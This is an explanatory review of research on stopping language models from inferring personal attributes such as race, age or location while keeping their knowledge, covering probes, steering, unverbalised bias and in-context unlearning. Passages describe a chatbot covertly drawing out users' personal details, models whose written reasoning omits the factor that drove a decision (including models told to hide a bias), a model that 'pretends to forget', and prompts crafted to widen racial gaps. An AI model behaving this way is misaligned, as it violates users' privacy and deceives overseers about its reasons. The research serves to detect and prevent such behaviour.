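# Suppressing specific inferences in language models while keeping their knowledge

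## What it means to suppress an inference

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, usually by training on a large part of the internet. It can often infer things about a person that they never wrote down. The college someone attended may suggest their race, and a turn of phrase may suggest their age or home town. Researchers have tried several ways to stop a model from making these inferences while leaving its knowledge in place.

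In a comment under an online post about commuting, the writer complains of a nasty intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right first pulls over to the left side of the junction and waits for the lights to change. Drivers do this mainly in Melbourne, where it keeps cars off the tram tracks. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the comment to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and it placed the writer in Melbourne. The phrase "hook turn" was a cue, a feature of the input from which a reader can guess a personal attribute.

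Deleting the link between hook turns and Melbourne would stop a model from guessing where the commuter lives, but it would also stop the model from helping a visitor who has hired a car there and wants to know why everyone is waiting on the wrong side. Tram routes, football clubs, suburb names and local slang also point to the city, so they would have to be deleted too, and the model would then know very little about Melbourne. The harm comes from applying such facts to a particular person who did not mean to reveal where they live. Suppression therefore stops a model from stating, using or representing an inference while keeping the facts that make it possible.

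### The first measurements

The hook-turn comment is synthetic, though close to real ones. For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand. They recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also rated their certainty in each label and how hard it had been to find. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, and asked nine models for their three best guesses at each.

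GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%, based on only 40 labels). On location, where it had no list of options to choose from, it reached 86.2%. In Meta's Llama 2 family, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest model to 66% for the largest.

These labels are themselves guesses, since nobody asked the Reddit users. The 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers on attributes that those readers had already found guessable, so GPT-4 would presumably do worse on a Reddit user picked at random. However, unlike the models, the human readers could see which forum each comment came from (a post in a Houston forum strongly suggests that its writer lives there) and could use a search engine for the hard cases. The models' cost and speed may be more worrying than their accuracy,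 since the researchers estimated that they worked at 240 times the speed of human readers for a hundredth of the price.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. So safeguards against memorisation, which have received most of the research effort, do not help here. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviews 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences and finds that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference and two other topics.

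Two existing protections did poorly. Staab and colleagues first ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which replaced every place, name, organisation, date, age and number it detected with an asterisk. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. The anonymiser worked best where the comments almost stated the attribute outright. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, where the cue was often a habit or a local expression instead of a name. An attribute can also be inferred from several cues together. In a passage from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a roundabout, a mall, an "Industrial Area" and the price of karak (a spiced tea) and snacks jointly point to Qatar, and an anonymiser might remove the price but leave the mention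 of karak.

The other protection was alignment, which here means training a model to decline harmful requests. Llama 2 refused none of the requests to profile a Reddit user, Anthropic's Claude refused 2.8% and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%. PaLM 2's figure probably overstates how often it refused because of the profiling, since many of its refusals involved comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter. These low rates are not very surprising, because developers at the time were mostly training models to avoid dangerous and offensive content.

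A chatbot can also draw out cues through conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated 224 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4 chatted pleasantly while trying to learn the user's age, sex and place of residence. A second copy played the user, with instructions not to reveal any of this. The first copy still guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

Mireshghallah and Li describe later models that can infer precise locations from seemingly anonymous photographs. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that this kind of leakage accumulates over repeated conversations.

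### Stating, using and representing an attribute

A developer who wants a model to "stop inferring race" could mean that the model should not *state* a person's race in its answers, not *use* it in a decision, or not *represent* it anywhere in its internal computations. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

Suppose an employer gives a model the résumé of an accountant who studied at Spelman College, a historically Black college for women. The employer asks for the applicant's race, and the model replies that it can't tell from a résumé. The employer then asks for a score, and the model gives 6 out of 10. When the employer changes only the college, to another of similar standing, the score rises to 7. The model quite possibly used the applicant's race in scoring the résumé, even though it never stated it.

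A difference in a model's scores for accounting applicants from two colleges may not come from the inference in question, because the colleges might differ in some way that matters for accounting, and because a model's scores can vary a little from one run to the next. Changing only the applicant's first name on a few hundred résumés would give better evidence, since a first name has no bearing on bookkeeping. This is a paired test, which compares a model's answers to two inputs that differ only in a cue.

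A model might also fail in the opposite way, telling anyone who asks that the applicant is probably a Black woman but giving both résumés the same score. Whether that is acceptable depends on the setting. An employer worried about discrimination cares mostly about the score, while for the commuter in Melbourne, all the harm comes from the model stating what it inferred.

A text can reveal an attribute without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this in messages that AI assistants write for their users. A second model is given only the outgoing message and makes up to three guesses at a private attribute of the user. An assistant that avoids the word "pregnant" still fails the test if the message contains enough hints for the second model to guess that the user is pregnant.

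The "represent" goal is appealing because it seems to settle the other two. A model with no trace of the applicant's race inside it could not state or use it, however the request was phrased. An attacker can also infer personal details from a model's internal numbers alone. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), an attacker who never saw an author's text, and had only 0.174% of the running memory that a Qwen model built up while reading it, could estimate the author's age with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for guessing the median age every time. The 300 authors were fictional and came from SynthPAI, a public collection of more than 7,800 comments that, as *SPARC* (2026) explains, language models wrote from synthetic profiles.

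The goal of not representing an attribute, taken literally, conflicts with keeping the model's knowledge. If the model reads the word "Spelman" and knows what Spelman is, it can infer the applicant's likely race, and so can anyone who recovers the college's name from the model's activations. The model could also rate the applicant lower because of the college's name without representing race at all. Realistically, a method can only prevent a specified kind of reader from extracting the attribute from a specified part of the computation.

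The law partly determines which attributes call for this treatment. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data. The list in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It does not include gender, age or home town, although employment law prohibits discrimination by sex and age. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, through deduction or cross-referencing, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Special Category Edition*. Amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in October 2026, according to White's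 *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred traits such as race, religion, politics, union membership or sexual orientation, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), current as of July 2026. A guess based on someone's college or Reddit comment does not use biometric data, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that sorting people by their social media activity falls outside the ban. Software that sorts résumés counts as high-risk under the act, but the amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the resulting duties to December 2027. The amended act also lets providers process special-category data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, which matters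 because many tests of suppression require data on people's actual race or religion.

### Where a method can act

When the employer submits the résumé, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises every token's vector based on the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Partway up the stack, the activation at "Spelman" can carry information about the college, its city and its students. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

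The model computes new activations for each text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, stay the same across texts and store the model's knowledge about Melbourne or Spelman. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until it predicts text well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to change how the model behaves.

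An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Researchers often find that a concept varies along a line in this space, which they call a direction. For example, activations from text about women lie further along one such line than activations from text about men. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a vector of length one in that direction, then the dot product *h·v* gives the position of *h* along the line. In two dimensions, if *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h·v* = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

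A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read an attribute from activations. The simplest kind computes a dot product like this one and checks whether the result is above a threshold. If women wrote half the texts in a test and a probe for the author's gender is right half the time, it has found nothing. If it is right 95% of the time, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. A probe that finds nothing doesn't show that the information is absent, since a different kind of probe might still find it.

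The four main methods of suppression act at different points in this process. Instructions and in-context unlearning change only the prompt. An instruction might be "do not consider race", while in-context unlearning adds examples that lead the model to answer as if it had never learned certain data. The weights stay the same, so the activation at "Spelman" may still carry information about the applicant's race. Concept erasure transforms the activations as they pass between layers so that a given class of probes can no longer read the attribute from them. Steering adds a vector *v* to the activations to shift the model's behavior. At each step, the developer replaces *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. Refusal training fine-tunes the model's weights to make it decline or hedge when someone asks for the attribute.

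Refusal training therefore mainly affects what the model states, and the accountant's score could stay the same. Erasure is meant to remove the representation so that the model has nothing to use. Instructions and steering vectors target behaviour, either the answer or the score, and neither guarantees anything about what the model still represents. The methods also require different levels of access. Anyone can write a prompt, but editing activations and most fine-tuning require a copy of the model. An employer who rents a closed model over the internet can usually do little more than write instructions and check the scores.

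## How models turn cues into attributes

For the word "Spelman" to lower the accountant's score because of her race, the word has to change the model's activations, and part of that change has to lie along a direction that represents race. Later layers then have to use that direction to compute the score. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the model may represent the applicant's likely race along a direction that no later layer uses, in which case the score won't depend on it.

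Even a faint cue can change the attribute a model infers. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models read a sentence about a person and then had to give the person's likely gender. In some sentences, a concept associated with women appeared in the scene, but the person didn't engage with it. The models answered "female" 34.8% of the time for these sentences, compared with 14.2% for a control sentence. Across all the concepts tested, a concept's presence in the scene shifted the answers about three-quarters as much as tying it directly to the person did.

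### What a probe can and can't show

Researchers use probes to look at the middle of the chain. To train one for gender, they collect a few hundred texts whose writers' gender they know, run each text through the model, and save the activation *h* at one token and one layer. They then look for a vector *w* and a number *b* such that *w·h + b* is positive for women and negative for men as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. Finally, they check how often the probe is right on texts it wasn't trained on.

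A flexible enough probe can memorise its training examples, so a good result doesn't even prove that the activations contain the attribute. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes Hewitt and Liang's check, which is to train the same probe again on random labels. If the probe does almost as well, it was mostly memorising. Linear probes usually pass this check, but more complicated ones often fail.

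A bigger problem is that the model may not use what the probe reads, since researchers train the two separately. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. For example, a language model often has to choose between "he" and "she", so it may track gender even during tasks where gender is irrelevant, such as checking arithmetic.

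Researchers test whether the model uses the information by editing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. If they remove the part of *h* that carries gender and every answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using it at that point. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues used this method. They also removed the same number of directions at random for comparison, since any damage to an activation might change the answer. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the model's task.

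Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The model judged statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. The task didn't involve demographics, but the method would carry over. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements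 and tested them on the other half (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones). So the features a probe relies on predict which ones the model uses better than chance, but not very well.

### Stereotypes and stated identities

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes to track a model's activations during a chat. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race and socio-economic status. In each conversation, a simulated user says hello, sometimes stating their group, and then asks six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. For instance, the user might say that they often eat miso soup and ask what else to try. The researchers took most of the stereotypes behind these questions from social science articles, and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

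The probes were trained only on the greetings, with an extra class, "no information", for greetings that revealed no identity. Their training data therefore contained no stereotypes. If a probe later classified someone who liked miso soup as Asian, the mention of the soup had moved the model's activations towards where a stated Asian identity would have put them.

When a user who had not stated their race raised six stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. In Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%. But when the user asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers, so asking the models directly would have suggested that they had made no such inference.

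Indirect requests sometimes drew out an assumption about the user's identity. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama was asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Llama may have been following the conversation's topics without inferring the user's race, so the researchers counted only answers that named a group outright or, for gender, used a pronoun. Stereotypes still changed the answers for some groups and models by that measure.

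Stating an identity helped but did not always prevent wrong inferences. When users gave their gender and then talked about things associated with a different one, the probes assigned the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect requests, such as one for a story about the user's favourite hobby, also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the pair of genders. For example, if a man stated his gender and then asked about clothing design, the story could portray him as a woman.

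Even in neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and Gemma's other probes became more random as the chat went on. This is a reason to rely more on the difference between stereotyped and neutral conversations than on any single percentage.

The researchers also tested whether the directions they had found could affect what the models wrote. They multiplied the probe's weights for a group by a constant and added the result to the activations in ten of the later layers. Pushing towards the identity a user had stated worked well, making the answers mention that identity more often. When the user had stated no identity, the researchers pushed towards "no information", but the answers to indirect requests generally mentioned the stereotyped group *more* often. A probe can apparently learn to detect that no identity was stated without providing a way to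 make the model disregard its guess.

### Real conversations

Real users rarely bring up six stereotypes in a row, so Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, studied about 34,500 English conversations between people and chatbots. The participants had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. The conversations came from two collections, one with participants from 75 countries and the other with participants from India and the United States.

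The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than the others in the study, to guess these attributes from single conversations in the first collection. It beat the baseline of always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, below the baseline's 73.2. Probes on Llama and Gemma generally beat chance in the later layers, but not by much.

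GPT-4 did much better on Staab and colleagues' Reddit profiles, but human readers had already found that they could guess those attributes, often from many comments by the same person. A single chat about credit card debt or the best way to reach the Uffizi reveals much less. The risk from inference probably depends heavily on how much text the model has and how personal that text is.

To see whether a user's group affected the advice they got, the researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation and had three models answer them. Differences between groups were often statistically significant but very small. For salaries, the significant gaps between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other domains, the widest gap was about 2.5 questions out of 50. But recommended salaries differed by up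 to $20,000 between individual conversations.

Much of this variation came from the topic. Llama recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budget travel or looking for a job. With Gemma, the average difference between two users' salary figures was almost the same whether or not they belonged to the same group. When the two had discussed different topics, it was $1,678 for users from the same group and $1,681 for users from different groups. When they had discussed the same topic, it was $1,494 and $1,508.

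Topics are correlated with groups, though. Younger participants talked more about job searches, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Controlling for topic reduced the influence of the demographic features by about 14%. If the model gives lower figures to anyone who mentions a job search, younger users will get lower figures on average even if the model never infers their age. Removing age from the activations may therefore have no effect on this difference.

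### Equal decisions from unequal activations

Conversely, a model can treat two groups alike while representing them differently in its activations. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied this at the Bank of England with mortgage applications. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with the same income, loan, credit score and county. Only the name differed, with one common among White Americans and the other common among Black Americans. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in just 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, so the model looks fair on a paired test.

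The researchers then computed a race vector for each layer. For every pair, they subtracted the activation for the White name from the activation for the Black name, both at the final token, where the model makes its decision. They averaged the results:

*μ* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*<sub>Black</sub> − *h*<sub>White</sub>)

Everything the two applications share cancels out, leaving the average effect of the name. The length of *μ* grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 just before the last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last layer.

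To see whether this difference could matter, they took 32 applications with White names that Gemma had approved and replaced *h* with *h + αμ*. At the highest strength, *α* = 40, in layers 18 to 24, almost all 32 approvals turned into denials. The same vector did little in the early or late layers. However, a vector taken from layer 46 and added at layer 24 flipped every approval at a strength of only 10, so the late layers seem to hold a signal that the model could use but doesn't. (The vector from layer 46 is also much longer, so a strength of 10 means a bigger push than it would with layer 24's own vector.)

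The race vector is about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so steering at a strength of 40 changes the activation by about 40%, far more than a name would. A change that large might turn approvals into denials for reasons that have little to do with race, particularly since Gemma denies nearly three-quarters of applications anyway. Steering in either direction produced hardly any approvals among applications that Gemma had denied. The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen 2.5, steering worked best on applications with Black names, and Llama 3.1 stopped giving coherent answers.

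As a control, the researchers computed vectors in the same way from pairs of names associated with the same race. These flipped far fewer decisions, which rules out the idea that swapping any two names would have the same effect. But the same-race vectors were also much shorter, so the intervention was weaker at equal *α*, and the researchers report no comparison at equal length. A random vector as long as *μ* would have been a useful additional control.

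Their more convincing evidence comes from changing the prompt, without editing activations. They had another model search for instructions that would widen the gap between the two sets of names without mentioning race. The most effective instruction was to favour applicants whose presentation, "including name and regional markers", resembled that of successful past borrowers. With this instruction, on names and applications that the search had not used, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Of the four winning instructions, the two that mentioned names produced the largest gaps. The other two produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points. So Gemma's equal approval rates under the ordinary prompt did not mean that it had lost the association. A lender who rewrote the prompt after testing the model would have to test it again.

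Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a similar split in how models represent a person's competence. They averaged the activations for statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for statements by beginners, and used the result as an expertise vector. A person's expertise score is the activation's position along that vector. Gemma 2 2B normally recommended hiring 49.6% of a set of candidates, but adding or subtracting the vector changed this to 74.6% or 24.8%, depending on the direction.

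The models then answered work questions from users who mentioned their gender, race or income. The scores differed between groups, even though these attributes are not evidence of competence. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored White and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian ones. The researchers used the reading level of the answers as a sign of how expert the model took the user to be. It varied with income but hardly with race or gender.

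In the hiring task, where only the candidate's name signalled race and gender, none of the three models hired any group at a significantly different rate. Fuentes and Mueller present this as another case of biased representations behind fair decisions, but the expertise scores for this task, reported in their appendix, didn't differ significantly either. The evidence for a hidden difference comes from the work questions, where users stated their group outright, so it doesn't show that a name on a résumé changes how competent the model represents the candidate to be.

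### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an employer might hope to catch the inference by reading that reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They call a factor an unverbalised bias if it shifts a model's decisions but the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

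Their method needs no access to activations. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that plays it down or removes it. A second check discarded the 42% of candidate attributes whose versions also differed in other ways. The model under test then decides on both versions. If an attribute has no effect, flips in its favour and against it should be about equally common, as with the 12 and 10 in the mortgage study. The researchers applied a stricter threshold the more attributes they tested, and dropped any attribute that was cited too often in the model's reasoning.

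The experiments covered seven models, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Most shifts were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Across six of the models, all 22 gender biases favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. These counts include several versions of the same test on the same model, such as changing the pronouns and changing the first name, so they aren't 43 separate findings, but the consistency is still striking. The method also revealed shifts that people might not have thought to look for, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

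The direction may surprise readers who expect models to repeat historical discrimination. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) suggests that later training is partly responsible. It finds that alignment moves a model's internal representations of gender and race towards higher hiring odds, and its representation of disability towards lower odds. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that the direction could depend on details of their test cases, since all their résumés were for one software engineering job.

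Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would seem sensible on its own. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

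The method is reasonably reliable. When the researchers instructed a model to have a bias and hide it, the method detected the bias 85% of the time, and it correctly set aside every bias the model stated openly. The automatic judge that decided whether the reasoning cited an attribute agreed with human readers in 84% of cases, and its errors tended to be missed hidden biases rather than false detections.

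The models differed a lot in how often they mentioned demographics. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok would remark that an applicant was probably from a minority, judging by her name, and in loan decisions it sometimes added that this was irrelevant. An employer who saw such remarks might want to train the model to stop making them, but that could remove the only visible sign of the inference while the name still affected the decision.

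## Instructions and examples in the prompt

The GDPR lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, but a company that has already trained a language model on the data cannot easily comply, because retraining a large model after every request would cost far too much. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, proposed adding a few examples to the prompt instead, so that the model answers as if it had never seen the deleted data. They did not design the method to stop a model from guessing someone's race or home town. If someone could adapt it for that purpose, it would be useful to an employer who rents a closed model and can change only the prompt.

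### In-context unlearning

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to rate its customers' finances. One training record says that Alice has a net worth of 30,000 and lives in zip code 1010, and it gives her the rating "positive". When Alice asks the company to delete her record, the company starts building its prompts in three steps:

1. It begins with Alice's record, but with a different rating, such as "neutral".
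2. It adds two to six other training records with their correct ratings.
3. It adds the customer it wants to rate, and the model predicts the rating.

The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about Alice, which training had raised. The correct records keep it from falling too far and keep the model's ratings of other customers accurate. The company doesn't need the model to be wrong about Alice, since a model that had never seen her record might still rate her "positive" because of her net worth, only with less confidence.

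Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore compared their method with actual retraining. They fine-tuned ten models on random samples of the data, so that some models had seen a given set of deleted examples and others had not. They gave the unlearning prompt to the models that had seen them. Then they measured each model's loss on the deleted examples, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. From these losses they computed a likelihood ratio:

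Λ = ∏ *p*<sub>unlearned</sub>(*ℓ*) / ∏ *p*<sub>retrained</sub>(*ℓ*)

Here *ℓ* is the loss on one deleted example, and the products run over all the deleted examples. The top line is the probability of these losses for a model that saw the examples and then "unlearned" them. The bottom line is their probability for a model that never saw the examples. A high ratio suggests that the model saw them. The researchers set the cut-off so that the test wrongly flagged models retrained without the examples 1% of the time. If the unlearning were perfect, the test would flag unlearned models 1% of the time too.

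The researchers used 25,000 examples each from film reviews, Amazon reviews, news articles and SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions. They deleted 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples at a time, mostly from small models in the open Bloom family. They compared the prompt with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make a model worse at the deleted examples. The prompt came closer than gradient ascent to the results of retraining in 14 of 16 cases. Gradient ascent left the model more accurate on new texts when there were few deletions, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 20, while the prompt's stayed about the same.

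On SQuAD the prompt reduced accuracy more. With ten deletions, the test's detection rate fell from 2.47% to 1.40%, but the model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. With five deletions, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.7%, but the detection rate was still 1.83%, so more than half of the excess over 1% remained. The rate was below 2.5% even without unlearning, which suggests that the models had not memorised much.

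The method seems to depend on the details of the prompt. It worked less well when the researchers left the deleted example's label correct, or when they mislabelled another example instead. With only two correct examples, the deleted example stood out more than it would have without the method.

To "forget" Alice's record this way, the company has to keep it and send it to the model with its queries. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to extract the prompt. The prompt also gets longer with each deletion request, and they consider large numbers of deletions infeasible with the current design.

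### How well it holds up

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested in-context unlearning in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), using TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the whole collection, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They scored each method on "forget quality", which is close to 1 when the model's answers about those authors are statistically similar to the answers of a model never trained on data about them.

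In-context unlearning had a forget quality of 0.405 for 2 authors, 0.088 for 10 and 0.006 for 20. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, and p-values tend to fall as the number of questions grows, so part of the decline may come from the measure itself. But three of the four methods that edit the weights scored above 0.9 on all of the same tests.

Editing the weights was less thorough than those scores suggest. When Gupta and colleagues questioned the edited models more persistently, much of the supposedly forgotten information resurfaced. They did not test in-context unlearning this way because it had already done badly on ordinary questions. There is little reason to expect it to do better, since it leaves the weights unchanged. *REBEL* (2026) says that prompt-based methods "deflect rather than remove information".

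The earlier *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) was more favourable, finding simple prompts and filters highly effective on several popular unlearning benchmarks. The disagreement is probably about what to measure. A filter that blocks every question about an author will pass a test that checks only whether the model gives the answer, and the paper suggests using such filters to find weaknesses in benchmarks. Some later work accepts that these methods produce a kind of refusal. *ICCU* (2026), for example, uses refusal rules in the prompt to handle deletion requests that keep arriving.

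Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, studied what happens inside a model that has learned to forget on request. If the prompt marks "Paris" as something to forget, the model should reply "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is but still answer questions about other places. Instructions without examples failed completely on the Llama 2 and Mistral models they tested. With five examples added, the smaller Llama 2 model replied "forgot" far too often. On general-knowledge questions, it gave that reply 95.7% of the time when it should have, but it correctly answered only 6.8% of the questions it was still supposed to answer.

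The researchers then fine-tuned the model to respond to the marker, which raised the 6.8% to 42.7% while keeping the other figure at 92.3%. To see how the model did this, they converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last layer. In their main example, "Paris" appeared in the intermediate layers and "forgot" replaced it only at the end, so the model still represented the fact it had stopped stating. They describe this as the model pretending to forget. Across all the questions, however, the correct answer usually was not the top candidate in the intermediate layers.

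### When the weights forget too much

A different drawback of editing the weights is that it can leave a model less able to use the forgotten facts when the prompt supplies them. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) used six weight-editing methods to make two models forget some of TOFU's invented authors. They then put the forgotten facts back into the prompt and asked about them. A model that had never heard of these authors could have found the answers in the prompt.

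Many of the edited models could not answer questions even when the prompt contained the answer. On Gemma 2B, the six methods reduced performance on these questions by 15.5% to 100%. In one case, the prompt explained how an author worked his childhood in Kuwait into his French writings, and the question asked how he did so. Five of the six edited models failed. One repeated the syllable "den", and another replied only "patrie". Peng and colleagues think that penalising a model for producing certain content can also suppress that content when it appears in the prompt. The method that did best trained the model towards new answers instead of penalising the old ones, but it was also less effective at making the model forget.

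Their remedy, context-aware unlearning, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

*J* = −*λ*<sub>f</sub>*L*<sub>f</sub> + *λ*<sub>r</sub>*L*<sub>r</sub> + *λ*<sub>c</sub>*C*

*L*<sub>f</sub> is the loss on the facts to forget, which should rise, and *L*<sub>r</sub> is the loss on the facts to keep, which should stay low. The new term, *C*, measures how far the edited model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. The *λ*s weight the terms. Adding *C* raised the average score on questions that included the fact in the prompt from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3 8B. Scores without the fact in the prompt changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points on average.

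Suppose a developer used ordinary unlearning to delete the link between hook turns and Melbourne. The model might then respond to a visitor with nonsense even if the visitor pasted in the local road rules. Context-aware unlearning should prevent that, but if someone pasted the road rules next to the commuter's comment, the model would presumably make the unwanted inference again and place the commuter in Melbourne.

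### From training examples to cues

All of these methods target things that the model learned from particular training data. The commuter's comment was never in the training data, and the model knows about hook turns from so many texts that deleting any one of them would not change its guess about the commuter. A model retrained without Alice's record can still guess the race or home town of anyone whose details appear in the prompt, so even perfect in-context unlearning would not prevent this kind of inference.

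The same trick might still work if the examples in the prompt broke the link between a cue and an attribute. For the commuter, such a prompt could look like this:

| Text in the prompt | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Comment: "Missed my train because of a hook turn." | Writer's home: Leeds |
| Comment: "There's a hook turn right outside my office." | Writer's home: Toronto |
| Question: "Why do drivers make hook turns?" | To keep cars off the tram tracks |
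| Question: "Which city is known for hook turns?" | Melbourne |
| The commuter's comment | Writer's home: (for the model to fill in) |

The two mislabelled comments correspond to Alice's altered record. They suggest that, in this prompt, a hook turn is not evidence of where a writer lives. The two factual questions correspond to the correctly labelled records and are meant to preserve the model's knowledge. Correctly labelled comments, such as one about a Sydney ferry with the label "Sydney", would be a mistake here because they would make the model more likely to keep inferring where writers live.

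Nobody appears to have tested a prompt like this, and it may not work for several reasons. The model might name a wrong city instead of declining to guess, which protects the commuter's privacy but could cause trouble for someone else. Labelling the comments "unknown" would avoid this, though the examples would then work more like an instruction to abstain. The prompt also covers only one cue, and the commuter may later mention a tram route or a football club. Success would also be hard to measure. Pawelczyk and colleagues could compare their results with a model that had never seen Alice's record, but retraining can't produce a model that knows hook turns are a Melbourne custom yet can't connect that to a comment about one.

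The model might also ignore the false labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that when the labels in a prompt were reversed, instruction-tuned models mostly answered from prior knowledge and scored well below chance at following the new labels. Those models are old, and current ones may follow reversed labels better.

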